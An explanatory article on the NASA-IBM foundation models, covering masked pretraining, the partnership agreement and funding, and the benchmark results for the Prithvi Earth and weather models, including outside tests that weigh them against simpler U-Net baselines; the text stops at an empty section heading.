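# The NASA-IBM foundation models, from Earth science to the Moon

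## What the partnership does and how a foundation model works

The NASA-IBM foundation models are a series of artificial-intelligence models that NASA and IBM build from NASA's scientific archives and release for anyone to adapt. A foundation model first goes through one long, general training run on a large body of mostly unlabelled data. Researchers then adapt it to many separate tasks, hoping that each will need far fewer examples than training a model from scratch. The series began with scientific text and satellite images of Earth, then expanded to weather and the Sun. On 10 September 2026, IBM (2026) announced the open release of the NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model, which extended the series to the Moon. According to IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon*, NASA's initial intended uses for the model are mapping small uncatalogued craters, investigating the Moon's volcanic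 history, and searching polar craters for ice.

### Large archives, few labels

NASA has far more data than its scientists can look at. Ramachandran, Lee and Murphy (2025), in *NASA's AI Foundation Models for Science*, put the archive at more than 150 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) in over 1.5 billion files, with about 50 petabytes arriving each year. They expect it to pass 500 petabytes by fiscal year 2029. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter alone has sent back nearly 2 petabytes since its launch in 2009, according to the description of the lunar model's dataset in *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026).

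Very little of this data comes with labels. A label is an answer that a person attaches to a piece of data, such as an outline around the flooded part of an image or a circle around a crater. Conventional machine learning needs labels for every task, and making them is slow. Murphy's *AI for NASA Science* describes a project that assessed 9.9 billion trees in 326,000 satellite images. People first had to mark 89,000 tree crowns by hand. Those labels are useful only for finding trees, so anyone who wants to find floods in the same images has to make new ones.

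IBM Research's *IBM and NASA team up to spur new discoveries about our planet*, a post that accompanied the partnership's public announcement, named the shortage of labelled examples as one of the main bottlenecks in applying machine learning to satellite data. The shortage is worse for the Moon. Patil and colleagues assembled nearly two million tiles (square pieces of map and image) for general training, but they had only 130 tiles with traced outlines of irregular mare patches, a rare kind of volcanic feature.

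An archive like this suits a method that can learn first from the millions of unlabelled examples and needs the hundreds of labelled ones only at the end.

### Pretraining, weights and fine-tuning

During training, a program cuts a satellite image into small square patches and hides some of them. The model, a neural network, predicts the hidden patches from the rest. The program compares the prediction with the originals and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, so that its prediction for the same image would be slightly better next time. The partnership's Earth and weather models have between 100 million and 2.3 billion weights. The program repeats this cycle over an enormous number of images, and nobody has to label them because the hidden patches provide the correct answers.

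This first stage is called pretraining, and the hide-and-predict version of it is called masked training. The idea came from language models, which learn by guessing words removed from sentences. Rahul Ramachandran, who leads NASA's work on AI for science, said in NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026) that the method needed only a slight modification to work on images.

Filling gaps teaches a model patterns that are useful for other tasks. To predict a hidden stretch of river well, the network needs weights that reflect how rivers continue, how fields meet them, and how water differs from wet soil in the wavelengths the satellite records. A network with such weights has already learned most of what it needs to tell water from land, even though it hasn't been trained for that task.

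Suppose an emergency agency wants flood maps. It takes the pretrained weights, attaches a small extra network that marks each pixel as flooded or dry, and trains the combination on images in which people have outlined the water. The error is now the difference between the model's outline and the human one. This second stage, called fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights, whereas a conventional model would start from random numbers. Running the finished model on new images is called inference. Juan Bernabé-Moreno, the IBM research director who leads the company's side of the collaboration, told NASA that as few as 500 examples of flooded or burned land are enough for the Earth model to detect such land across the whole planet. That figure comes from one of the model's builders and covers only two tasks, so other tasks may need more examples.

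Ramachandran and colleagues write the two stages as two functions. Pretraining produces a function *F* that turns an input *x* (the image) into a representation *z*, a set of numbers that summarises what is in it:

*F*(*x*) = *z*

Fine-tuning produces a function *G* that turns the representation into the output *y* that somebody actually wants, here the flood map:

*G*(*z*) = *y*

*F* takes a lot of computation to train, but everyone can share it, while each task needs its own *G*, which takes much less. The division isn't strict, because fine-tuning often changes *F* as well. How much of *F* to leave unchanged is a practical choice that affects the results.

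Pretraining a foundation model takes a high-performance computing cluster and a team that understands both the data and the engineering. Ramachandran and colleagues say an individual researcher can then adapt the model with a small labelled dataset. They also list weighing cost against scientific benefit among the lessons of the first two years. The expense of pretraining makes sense only if enough people reuse the model, and there is some evidence of reuse that nobody planned. Soon after the first Earth model came out, a group wrote to the team to say it was using the model to predict locust breeding grounds in Africa, which it had been unable to do before.

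Foundation models can reduce the number of labels each task needs, but they have not eliminated the work of labelling. IBM Research's *AI for seeing the forest — and the trees* overstates the case when it credits them with having done so. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that most of these models still need some fine-tuning for each new task, and fine-tuning needs labels. Patil and colleagues, for example, thank four helpers for circling lunar craters by hand. Whether a foundation model reduces the labels needed for a given task has to be measured. The cleanest way is to fine-tune a second copy of the same network that was never pretrained (a random-start control) and see how much worse it does.

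### The agreement between NASA and IBM

The partnership's legal basis is a Space Act Agreement, a type of contract NASA uses for joint work with outside partners. The agreement is between NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. It consists of an umbrella agreement with an annex for each body of work.

NASA and IBM signed the first of these, *Annex Number SAA8-2233097.1*, on 2 November 2022. That was about four weeks before ChatGPT was released, although NASA later wrote that researchers saw their opportunity when ChatGPT and similar models appeared around the end of that year. The annex covered a language model for scientific text. NASA was to provide datasets and staff who could vouch for their quality, and IBM was to develop and train the model. NASA also agreed to withhold any data that it could not release publicly or that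 fell under export controls. This removed one obstacle to releasing the model openly, which both parties had intended from the start.

IBM (2023) publicly announced the partnership on 1 February 2023, with two projects. One was a model that would learn from Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2, a satellite record of changes in land cover and land use. The other was a searchable collection of Earth science literature, for which IBM had already trained a language model on nearly 300,000 journal articles. IBM named a weather and climate model as a possible later project but did not mention the Sun or the Moon.

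A further annex, NASA's *Annex Number SAA8-2233097.2*, followed in July 2023 and is the clearest statement of each party's responsibilities. NASA gives access to the data, and IBM builds the satellite model, with a preliminary version due within six months. The two set the tests and publicise the results together. No funds pass between them, and each pays for its own participation.

NASA did not hire IBM to do this work. The annex also had IBM deploy the models on watsonx.ai, its commercial AI platform, and test them on its own AI hardware, so the company got to try its products on demanding data. Bernabé-Moreno says IBM's main motive is to advance the state of the art, and the company is now applying the same approach to the electrical grid. NASA wants to get more science out of missions it has already paid for.

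The July 2023 annex could last at most two years. Unless the parties extended it, it expired before either the solar or the lunar model was released, so its rule about money is firm evidence only for the earlier work.

The division of work, with NASA supplying data and IBM the engineering, also loosened as the series grew. The second Earth model was trained at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. *NASA, IBM Release Heliophysics AI Foundation Model Trained on Solar Data* (Leese, 2025) credits a NASA team at Marshall as co-creator of the solar model. IBM Research says more than a dozen research universities contributed to the wider family of models.

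### Who built the lunar model, and who paid

By 2026 the work had spread to many institutions, as the two papers behind the lunar release show. Patil and colleagues describe the dataset, and *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. The same 22 people wrote both. Seven work at IBM Research and six at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, one of whom also has a post at Marshall. The others come from Marshall, NASA Headquarters, NASA's Goddard and Ames centres, the Universities Space Research Association, the SETI Institute, Howard University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with several people holding two affiliations.

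According to the dataset paper's list of contributions, Michael Barker, a specialist in lunar topography at Goddard, administered the science side of the project, and Sujit Roy, of Alabama and Marshall, administered the foundation-model side. Both IBM and Alabama contributed machine-learning work to the lunar model. Three of the four missions that supplied measurements were American, and the fourth was Japan's Kaguya.

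Public money paid for a substantial part of the lunar work. Fraccaro and colleagues acknowledge only NASA award 80MSFC25M0084. Patil and colleagues acknowledge the same award and an earlier NASA grant, and a separate NASA agreement supported two of the Goddard scientists. Patil and colleagues also thank the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing, for two grants. The chip maker NVIDIA contributed to one of these grants, and Voltage Park, a cloud-computing company, contributed to the other. The acknowledgements list neither the sums nor the institution that received the NASA award. If the 2023 rule still applied, IBM covered the time of its own seven researchers.

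### One model for each science division

NASA's Science Mission Directorate has five divisions: Earth science, heliophysics (the study of the Sun and its influence on the solar system), planetary science, astrophysics, and biological and physical sciences. The office of NASA's chief science data officer wants a foundation model for each, plus one language model for all five. Ramachandran and colleagues call this the "5+1" strategy.

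The language model is INDUS, a suite of models that NASA and IBM Research trained on scientific literature and technical documents from all five fields. INDUS is an encoder, which turns text into numerical representations for searching, sorting and tagging documents. NASA has compared it to ChatGPT, but it does not hold a conversation. It did better than general-purpose models of similar design in tests that its developers built, and it now helps run NASA's Science Discovery Engine, a search tool for the agency's data and documents.

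By late 2026, three of the five divisions had a model. NASA's *Super Intelligence for Science* page lists four models: two for Earth science, one for heliophysics and one for planetary science. It lists none for astrophysics or for biological and physical sciences, so the "5" at the top of the page is the plan rather than the current count. The page's title follows a September 2026 executive order on what the government is to call AI.

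The plan has also run late. In 2025 Ramachandran and colleagues expected a first lunar model that October, but it arrived eleven months after that. They had tentatively planned to start the biological and physical sciences model in autumn 2025, but in January 2026 NASA described that model and the astrophysics model as still to be planned. NASA was then planning a Mars model, which would be the second for planetary science.

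### The releases so far

The first four entries below give the month of the paper that introduced each model, though the model may have been released somewhat earlier or later. The last two entries give release dates, from Leese for the Sun model and from IBM and NASA (2026) for the Moon model.

- October 2023: Prithvi-EO-1.0, for satellite images of land in the United States.
- May 2024: INDUS, for scientific text.
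- September 2024: Prithvi WxC, for weather and climate.
- December 2024: Prithvi-EO-2.0, the larger successor to the first Earth model.
- 20 August 2025: Surya, for images of the Sun.
- 10 September 2026: the NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model, for the Moon, together with its dataset, SomBench.

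## Pretraining on satellite images of Earth

The first models in the series learned from satellite images of land. They use the simplest form of masked training, in which the network directly predicts the missing pixels. *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prithvi-EO-1.0, which has 100 million weights and is named after the Sanskrit word for Earth. *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second version with up to 600 million weights. On some tasks, both versions need fewer labeled examples than a network trained from scratch. In tests by other groups, however, small networks built for a single task have often matched or beaten them.

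### The archive and the sampling

Both versions learned from Harmonized Landsat Sentinel-2 (HLS), an archive that merges images from two satellite programmes. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 each pass over the same ground every 16 days and record it at 30 metres per pixel. Europe's Sentinel-2A and 2B return about every five days and record at 10 to 20 metres. NASA adjusts the measurements so they form one series at 30 metres, with a new image every two or three days. The archive held 3.61 petabytes when Jakubik and colleagues chose it. The images come in tiles about 110 kilometres on a side, with up to 15 bands (ranges of wavelength). Prithvi uses six: blue, green, red, near infrared and two bands of shortwave infrared.

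Most of the archive is repetitive, since one desert image looks much like another, and a random sample would contain mainly the most common landscapes. Jakubik and colleagues therefore used 42 years of temperature and rainfall records to divide the contiguous United States into 20 groups of regions, and sampled equally from each group. They discarded image pieces with clouds or missing values. This left about a terabyte of images from the Landsat half of the archive, all from a single year. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), a paper on a rival mapping model, gives that year as 2017.

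Reading the data fast enough was difficult because each batch of 128 training examples, with three dates and six bands per example, required opening 2,304 separate files. The team repacked the selected pieces into Zarr, a format for large numerical arrays, which cut the time for one pass through the data on eight processors from 690 seconds to 381.

### Masked training, step by step

A training example for the first model consists of three images of the same square of land on three dates. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and covers an area 6.7 kilometres wide. The program cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches per image and 3 × 196 = 588 per example. Each patch covers a square 480 metres wide and contains 16 × 16 × 6 = 1,536 numbers, one for each pixel in each of the six bands.

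Video models often use patches that span several frames, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Satellite images of one place may be weeks apart, so Jakubik and colleagues limited each patch to a single date.

The network turns every patch into a token, a list of numbers of fixed length *D*, and adds a code for the patch's row, column and date. Without the code it could not tell a patch in the top left corner from one in the bottom right. The code consists of sines and cosines of different wavelengths:

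code(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*D*))

code(*pos*, 2*i* + 1) = cos(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*D*))

Here *pos* is the position and *i* counts through the entries of the list. Neighbouring positions get more similar codes than distant ones.

Next the program hides 441 of the 588 patches (75%), chosen at random. If it hid only a few, the network could fill most gaps by copying the surroundings and would learn little. The encoder, the part of the network that people later reuse, processes only the 147 visible patches. This saves computation because the encoder is a transformer, which compares every patch with every other, and 147 patches form only about one-sixteenth as many pairs as 588.

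A smaller network, the decoder, then receives the encoder's output for the visible patches, plus 441 identical placeholders that carry only a position and a date. It predicts all 1,536 numbers for each hidden patch. The program scores the prediction by its mean squared error:

error = (1 / (441 × 1,536)) × Σ (*x* − *x̂*)²

where *x* is a true value, *x̂* is the predicted one, and the sum runs over every value in every hidden patch. It then adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the decoder. Jakubik and colleagues ran 1,000 passes through the data on up to 64 processors.

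The squared error on images held back from training fell to 0.0364. Since the inputs are standardised band by band, the typical error was about a fifth of a standard deviation. In one held-back example, a circular shape changed colour between dates, and the model predicted the change although most of the shape was hidden on all three dates. The model's reconstructions were highly accurate with half of an image hidden, but with 90% hidden they were accurate only near the visible patches. When a hidden patch is equally likely to be bare soil or green crop, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a blend that matches neither.

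After pretraining, researchers usually discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder with a new output network for each task.

### What the second version changed

The first model's developers listed its limits. It was pretrained on images of one country from one year, with three dates per example, and it showed no clear improvement over other models in handling seasonal change. On some tasks it did not beat the best existing models, and the developers took this as a reason to try a larger, global model.

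For the new training set, Szwarcman and colleagues collected 4.2 million examples, compared with roughly 250,000 for version 1. They chose tiles by land cover and ecoregion, took extra tiles from cities and mixed landscapes, and covered 778 of the world's 846 ecoregions. They reduced the number of tiles of open sea and desert, whose extreme brightness made training unstable. Each example now had images from four dates between 2014 and 2023, to give the model more to learn about seasons. The dates were one to six months apart so that consecutive images would differ.

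The model was expanded into two larger sizes, with 300 million and 600 million weights. The 600-million-weight model uses smaller patches, 14 pixels wide, so one example becomes 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 tokens. Training it took about 58,000 processor-hours, compared with 21,000 for the smaller model.

The last change was to give the model the location and date of each image. A brown field means different things in January and July, and the pixels alone don't show the month. The network encodes the latitude, longitude, year and day of the year with the same kind of sines and cosines as the patch positions, multiplies the result by a learned factor, and adds it to every token. Many users don't have this information, so the training program withheld the date or the location a tenth of the time, which taught the model to work without it.

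The team tested the changes on GEO-Bench, a set of 12 labelled datasets with a fixed procedure of ten tuning attempts per model followed by ten repeated runs. A version with the old design and 100 million weights, trained on the new data, scored 3% higher than Prithvi-EO-1.0. Using the larger network as well brought the total gain to 8%. Models given time and place did better overall than those without, though the two 600-million-weight versions tied on burn scars. Prithvi-EO-2.0 also outscored six other Earth models on this benchmark.

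### The makers' tests on floods, fires and crops

In most of the tests, a model assigns a class to each pixel of an image. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both the model and the human labeller marked, divided by the area that either of them marked. If each marks 100 pixels as water and 80 of them coincide, the score is 80 / 120, or 67%. Averaging over all classes gives the mean IoU, which can overstate a model's performance when one class, such as dry land, is large and easy to identify.

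Jakubik and colleagues tested Prithvi's flood mapping on Sen1Floods11, a collection of labelled images from 11 floods on six continents. Prithvi scored 81.3% on water after 50 passes of fine-tuning, while the baseline published with the dataset scored 24.2%. Very little of that gap came from pretraining, because a control that started from random weights reached 80.7%. After 500 passes, Prithvi scored 82.99% and the control 82.97%. Pretraining did speed up fine-tuning. The pretrained network overtook a standard transformer after about 25 passes, while the control needed 55.

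Pretraining added a little more on burn scars from wildfires in the United States, with 805 labelled scenes. Prithvi scored 73.6%, the control 72.3% and a U-Net-type baseline 71.0%. A U-Net is a compact network, dating from 2015, that shrinks an image to a coarse summary and then expands it again, carrying fine detail across at each step. On a map of 13 crop and land-cover types, the first Prithvi had a mean IoU of 42.6%, almost the same as a U-Net's 42.0%.

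The better evidence for Prithvi is how well it performed with fewer labeled examples. Halving the flood training set from 252 images to 126 barely lowered its score, which stayed above 80% even with close to 90% of the labels removed. These flood tests used a larger network than the released one. For burn scars, cutting the training set from 540 images to 135 gave similar results. In a fourth task, filling in ground hidden by clouds, Prithvi trained on 400 examples beat a competing network trained on 6,231. That task suits Prithvi unusually well because it also filled gaps in images during pretraining.

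Version 2 did better than version 1 on all three mapping tasks. Szwarcman and colleagues report 83.1% on flood water, up from 79.6%, and 83.2% on burn scars, up from 76.8%. On American crops, the mean IoU rose from 42.7% to 50.7%, while a U-Net scored 42.6%. The crop result is the most convincing, because the new data was meant to help the model learn seasonal change. The flood gain is harder to interpret, because the first paper had already reported 82.99% after longer fine-tuning with a different output network, so the set-up may account for much of the difference.

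The second paper also repeated several tests with most of the labels removed. The table gives the results for the 600-million-weight model. The landslide and French crop scores are mean IoU. The other two are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Task and comparison model | Comparison, all labels | Prithvi, all labels | Labels kept | Comparison, few labels | Prithvi, few labels |
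|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslides (U-Net) | 70.4 | 70.4 | about 1% (50 images) | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| Land cover in Europe (ViViT) | 72.7 | 76.1 | 6.25% | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| Crop types in Europe (ViViT) | 81.5 | 84.6 | 6.25% | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Crop types in France (U-TAE) | 52.9 | 53.4 | 10% | 36.9 | 37.4 |

On landslides, the two models tie when labels are plentiful, and Prithvi leads by seven points when there are only 50 images. In both European tasks, Prithvi with half the labels beat ViViT, a transformer trained from scratch, with all of them. In France, Prithvi hardly reduced the number of labels needed compared with U-TAE, a network designed for this kind of crop series. Both models dropped by 16 points with only a tenth of the labels. All these comparison models differ from Prithvi in design as well as training, so the margins overstate or understate the contribution of pretraining alone.

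In one of its makers' own tests, estimating the mass of Finnish forests, Prithvi did clearly worse than the winner of an earlier public contest. The 300-million-weight Prithvi had an average error of 33.4, against the winner's 27.5. Szwarcman and colleagues explain that optical satellites record only the top of the canopy, while the winner also used radar, which penetrates to the branches and trunks. When they added radar to Prithvi's input, its error rose to 36.5, probably because its pretraining had not included radar. They suggest giving radar a separate encoder.

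### Outside tests of the first model

An early outside test compared Prithvi with a U-Net on the same flood images its makers had used. The U-Net scored 2.5 points higher on water in regions that also appeared in the training data, but Prithvi led by 8.6 points in regions that did not. Jakubik and colleagues replied that the first result was "not unexpected", because a dedicated U-Net can fit the floods of known regions very closely, and that the main promise of a foundation model is adapting to unseen regions. This is a reasonable reply for floods, since the next one is usually somewhere new. NASA researchers still rely on this argument, and *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) cites Prithvi's lead over U-Net on unfamiliar floods as one reason for choosing version 2.

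Marsocci, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test, *PANGAEA*, with less favourable results. They compared 12 pretrained models with a U-Net and a transformer on 11 tasks. They froze each pretrained encoder and trained only an output network on top, but trained the U-Net and the transformer from scratch for each task. The first Prithvi had 126 million weights, including its output network, and the U-Net had 15 million. Scores are mean IoU, except for forest mass, where the score is an error and lower is better.

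| Task | Prithvi 1.0, all labels | U-Net, all labels | Prithvi 1.0, 10% of labels | U-Net, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars, US | 83.6 | 84.5 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Floods, global | 90.4 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
| Marine pollution, global | 50.0 | 54.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Crops, France | 33.9 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| Crops, South Sudan | 43.1 | 47.6 | 27.7 | 13.9 |
| Field boundaries, Southeast Asia | 26.9 | 46.3 | 35.0 | 34.8 |
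| Land cover, China | 46.8 | 60.5 | 30.0 | 52.6 |
| Land cover, global | 27.9 | 39.5 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| Building damage, global | 49.4 | 58.7 | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Building change, global | 56.5 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Forest mass, Finland (error) | 40.0 | 35.7 | 41.2 | 40.4 |

The U-Net won ten of the eleven tasks with all the labels and eight with a tenth of them. Those eight included floods and burn scars, the tasks on which the makers had based their case, although the margins there were small. The gaps were widest on sharp images of towns and fields, which look nothing like 30-metre Landsat data. Some other pretrained models did benefit when labels were scarce. CROMA, which learned from paired radar and optical images, was among the top two on six tasks with only 10% of the labels.

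Some of the individual PANGAEA scores must be noisy, because Prithvi's score on two tasks rose when Marsocci and colleagues removed 90% of the labels. Freezing the encoder also put the pretrained models at a disadvantage, and Jakubik and colleagues had already found that it lowered Prithvi's scores on burn scars. Marsocci and colleagues tried full fine-tuning and saw no consistent benefit, but in a later benchmark, GEO-Bench-2, frozen encoders did markedly worse and freezing changed how the models ranked. The PANGAEA scores are also for version 1 of Prithvi, which is no longer the current version.

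Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which a simple U-Net beat Prithvi at finding buildings. It also reports that the first Earth model to beat U-Nets consistently on PANGAEA was TerraMind, whose design the lunar model adapts. By contrast, *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) cites a land-cover study in which Prithvi scored 62.4% and a U-Net 36.4%, and a study of debris-covered glaciers that found an 8% improvement over U-Net.

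A gap as large as 26 points can reflect a weak baseline as much as Prithvi's strength. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) examined this for maps of farm fields in six regions. A U-Net trained from scratch on the true field outlines was competitive with a frozen Prithvi in five regions, and clearly ahead in one of them, Vietnam. In India, the sixth region, Prithvi did better, scoring about 0.98 to the U-Net's 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every field pixel above every non-field pixel. The study could not identify the reason. It concluded that the large advantages reported for foundation models in this task came mostly from weak baselines.

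### Where Prithvi ranks now

Comparing scores from different papers is risky. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 152 papers on Earth models. The audit found 47 cases where published scores for the same model, on the same test and under the same protocol, differed by at least five points. Newer benchmarks therefore evaluate many models with the same code.

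In *GEO-Bench-2*, Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 14 models on 19 datasets. IBM and NASA staff are among the co-authors, so the test is only partly independent. On the core set of tasks, the largest Prithvi came fifth and the 300-million-parameter version came ninth, while ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, came second. The largest Prithvi ranked second, behind TerraMind, on tasks that need infrared bands, but eighth on images sharper than 10 metres per pixel. It came fourth on series of images, but the test encoded each date separately and averaged the results, so Prithvi could not use what it had learned about change between dates.

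Prithvi faced stronger competition a year later. In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues published results for 100 models, including Prithvi, on 20 datasets. General vision models took 14 of the top 20 places in the ranking for map-drawing tasks. The highest-ranked of these was DINOv3, which was trained on images from the web. SwinV2-B, the photograph-trained network that the lunar team also used as a baseline, came fifth. The other six places in the top 20 went to Earth models, including TerraMind and three versions of OlmoEarth, but no version of Prithvi.

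Training on satellite data still helps when visible colours are not enough. On Sentinel-2 images of floods, the best OlmoEarth model scored 88.8%, TerraMind 87.0% and DINOv3 76.3%. The order reversed on buildings in sharp aerial or satellite photographs. Prithvi was designed for tasks that need more than visible colours, but newer Earth models now lead on them.

Prithvi also trails on long image series, which its second version was also meant to handle well. On the benchmark in *Analemma ∞* (2026), Prithvi-EO-2.0 had an error score of 17.9 with all the labels, compared with 13.1 for TESSERA, the leader, and 13.8 for OlmoEarth. Part of the gap may come from the input, since Prithvi used four images a year, while OlmoEarth used twelve and TESSERA used the full year. With only 1% of the labels, errors were higher and the three models were within about four points of one another.

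## Pretraining on weather and climate records

Prithvi WxC, the weather and climate model that IBM (2024) released with NASA on 23 September 2024, learned gap-filling and forecasting together because weather changes by the hour and most users of weather data want forecasts. The Earth models learned by filling hidden patches in images taken weeks apart. A network can fill a gap in a temperature map from the surrounding temperatures at the same moment, without learning where the warm air is going. But a front travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 300 kilometres in six hours, or about six cells on the grid of NASA's global weather archive.

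Most AI weather models learn only to forecast. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) names FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS as prominent examples, and says they match or beat physics-based forecasts on certain benchmarks while running orders of magnitude faster. Schmude, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Prithvi WxC*, wanted a model that could also handle tasks whose input and output describe the same moment, such as sharpening a coarse temperature map. Forecasting is poor preparation for these tasks because when the lead time (how far ahead the model predicts) is zero, a network can achieve zero error by copying its input. Hiding half of the input during training prevents this, and also resembles real observations, which are patchy.

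### The MERRA-2 archive

Prithvi WxC was pretrained on MERRA-2, a NASA reanalysis that runs from 1980 to the present. To make a reanalysis, scientists run a weather model through past decades and repeatedly correct it with observations from the time. This gives a complete map of the atmosphere every three hours, even for places where nobody measured anything, so the maps are partly the weather model's estimates.

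Each map has 360 × 576 cells, each roughly 50 by 62.5 kilometres. Twenty variables describe conditions at or near the surface or in the whole column of air, including temperature, wind, soil wetness and radiation. Ten more, including wind, humidity and cloud, are given at each of 14 heights, up to about 20 kilometres. That makes 20 + 10 × 14 = 160 values per cell, or about 33 million per map. Schmude and colleagues trained the model on maps from 1980 to 2019 and kept later years for validation.

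### Predicting the departure from normal

The model receives two maps, one for the present and one from 3 to 12 hours earlier, with half of the input hidden. It must produce a complete map for 0, 6, 12 or 24 hours ahead. Both intervals vary randomly from one example to the next. At zero hours the model only fills in the hidden data, and at longer lead times it also forecasts.

Several AI forecasters predict how much each value will change from the present, so that they need not relearn everything that stays the same. At a lead time of zero the change is zero everywhere, and the task becomes trivial again. Schmude and colleagues instead had the model predict the departure from climatology, the normal value for that place, day of the year and time of day:

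[*X̂*(*t* + *δ*) − *C*(*t* + *δ*)] / *s* = *f*( *M*[(*X*(*t*) − *μ*)/*σ*, (*X*(*t* − *τ*) − *μ*)/*σ*], (*C*(*t* + *δ*) − *μ*)/*σ*, *S*, *δ*, *τ* )

- *X*(*t*) is the true state of the atmosphere at time *t*, and *X̂* is the predicted state.
- *δ* is the lead time, and *τ* is the interval between the two input maps.
- *C* is the climatology, and *s* is the typical size of a departure from it.
- *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each variable.
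- *M* hides half of the input, and *f* is the network.
- *S* holds fixed information such as elevation, together with the date and hour.

Suppose the normal temperature in a town at noon on 1 May is 20 °C, and the true temperature is 26 °C. If *s* is 4 °C, the correct answer is (26 − 20) / 4 = 1.5. The network gets the normal value as an input, so it does not have to learn that May is warmer than January or that noon is warmer than midnight.

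The climatology combines 20 years of data with a weighted average over 61 neighbouring days, so each normal value is calculated from 20 × 61 = 1,220 numbers. Departures in cloud water high in the atmosphere can be as small as 10⁻²⁶, and dividing by values of *s* that small made training unstable at first, so Schmude and colleagues set a minimum of 10⁻⁷ for *s*.

### Local and global attention

The network turns each square of 2 × 2 cells into a token, which gives 51,840 tokens per example. If it compared them all with one another, as the Earth models do, each block (one round of comparison and processing) would have to handle about 2.7 billion pairs.

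Prithvi WxC divides the globe into 216 windows of 240 tokens. A local block compares the tokens within each window. A global block then compares tokens that hold the same position in different windows, such as the top-left token of every window. A pair of these blocks needs about 24 million comparisons, less than a hundredth of the number needed to compare every token with every other. Information from any token can still reach any other in two steps. The encoder has 13 local and 12 global blocks, the decoder has 3 local and 2 global blocks, and the whole network has 2.3 billion weights.

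The masking follows the same division, with training alternating between hiding scattered tokens and hiding entire windows. Schmude and colleagues credit the hiding of entire windows for the model's ability to work on a single region as well as the globe.

This first phase took 100,000 steps on 64 processors. A second phase prepared a copy of the model for forecasting. It used no masking and kept both intervals at six hours. It also included rollouts of up to three steps, in which the model's own forecast became its next input. Errors in near-surface wind counted ten times as much as errors in near-surface temperature, and a hundred times as much as errors in most other surface variables.

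The project released both versions. Ecosyste.ms' *Prithvi WxC*, a copy of the project's code page, includes a notice from 25 March 2025 that bugs in the earlier code had caused incorrect outputs and worse results than the paper reported. Outside tests run before that date may therefore understate the model's performance.

### Rebuilding and forecasting the weather

Without any fine-tuning, the first version could rebuild the global atmosphere from 5% of the tokens when they were scattered, and from 25% of the windows when large areas were missing. It lost some fine detail at these extremes. When less of the input was hidden, the error for a map six hours ahead was not much larger than for the present one. Schmude and colleagues introduced this test, so there are no scores from other models for comparison.

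Schmude and colleagues used the second version to forecast up to five days ahead and compared it with published scores for several AI models and for IFS, the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Prithvi WxC did very well at 6 and 12 hours, especially on surface temperature. It did less well at longer range, and after about 66 hours it was worse than Pangu-Weather, a 2022 model. The comparison is only approximate, even at short range, because Prithvi WxC was scored against MERRA-2, while the others were scored against finer European data. Schmude and colleagues speculate that masking explains the strong early results, but they don't report a version trained without it.

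Prithvi WxC also forecast the paths of 23 strong Atlantic hurricanes from 75 starting times. After five days, its average position error was 200 kilometres smaller than that of two versions of FourCastNet, one trained on MERRA-2 and the other on ERA5, Europe's higher-resolution reanalysis. The ERA5 version predicted the storms' pressure and wind speed slightly better. The result is weakened by overlap with the training data. According to the paper's list of storms, 25 of the 75 starting times fall in 2017 to 2019, years included in the model's training data. FourCastNet is also an older model, and the test left out Pangu-Weather, which had already outperformed Prithvi WxC at longer lead times.

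### Sharpening coarse maps

Downscaling means estimating a detailed map from a coarse one. Planners need the added detail because climate projections often come on grids too coarse for a city or a valley.

Schmude and colleagues made MERRA-2 maps of air temperature six times coarser and blurred them. They froze the core of Prithvi WxC, added new layers before and after it, and trained those layers to restore the original maps. In a second test, they sharpened simulated daily temperatures over Europe from a resolution of 150 kilometres to 12.5 kilometres. They trained on a simulation with high greenhouse gas emissions and tested on one with lower emissions. The table gives the typical error across the map in degrees Celsius.

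| Method | World, 2021 | Europe, simulated 2096–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest coarse value | 3.22 | 1.89 |
| Blend neighbouring coarse values | 3.08 | 1.47 |
| Prithvi WxC | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Both baselines are simple interpolation, which cannot add detail, so almost any trained network should beat them. Schmude and colleagues also point out that Prithvi WxC cut interpolation's error by a factor of four at sixfold coarsening, while an earlier benchmark reported a factor of two at twofold coarsening. This comparison is weak evidence, because interpolation gets worse as the map gets coarser, which leaves more room for improvement. The most useful comparison is with a dedicated model for Europe, which had an error of 0.55 against Prithvi WxC's 0.44, but the Prithvi WxC result covers a larger area, includes the sea and uses different years.

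### Estimating the effect of small atmospheric waves

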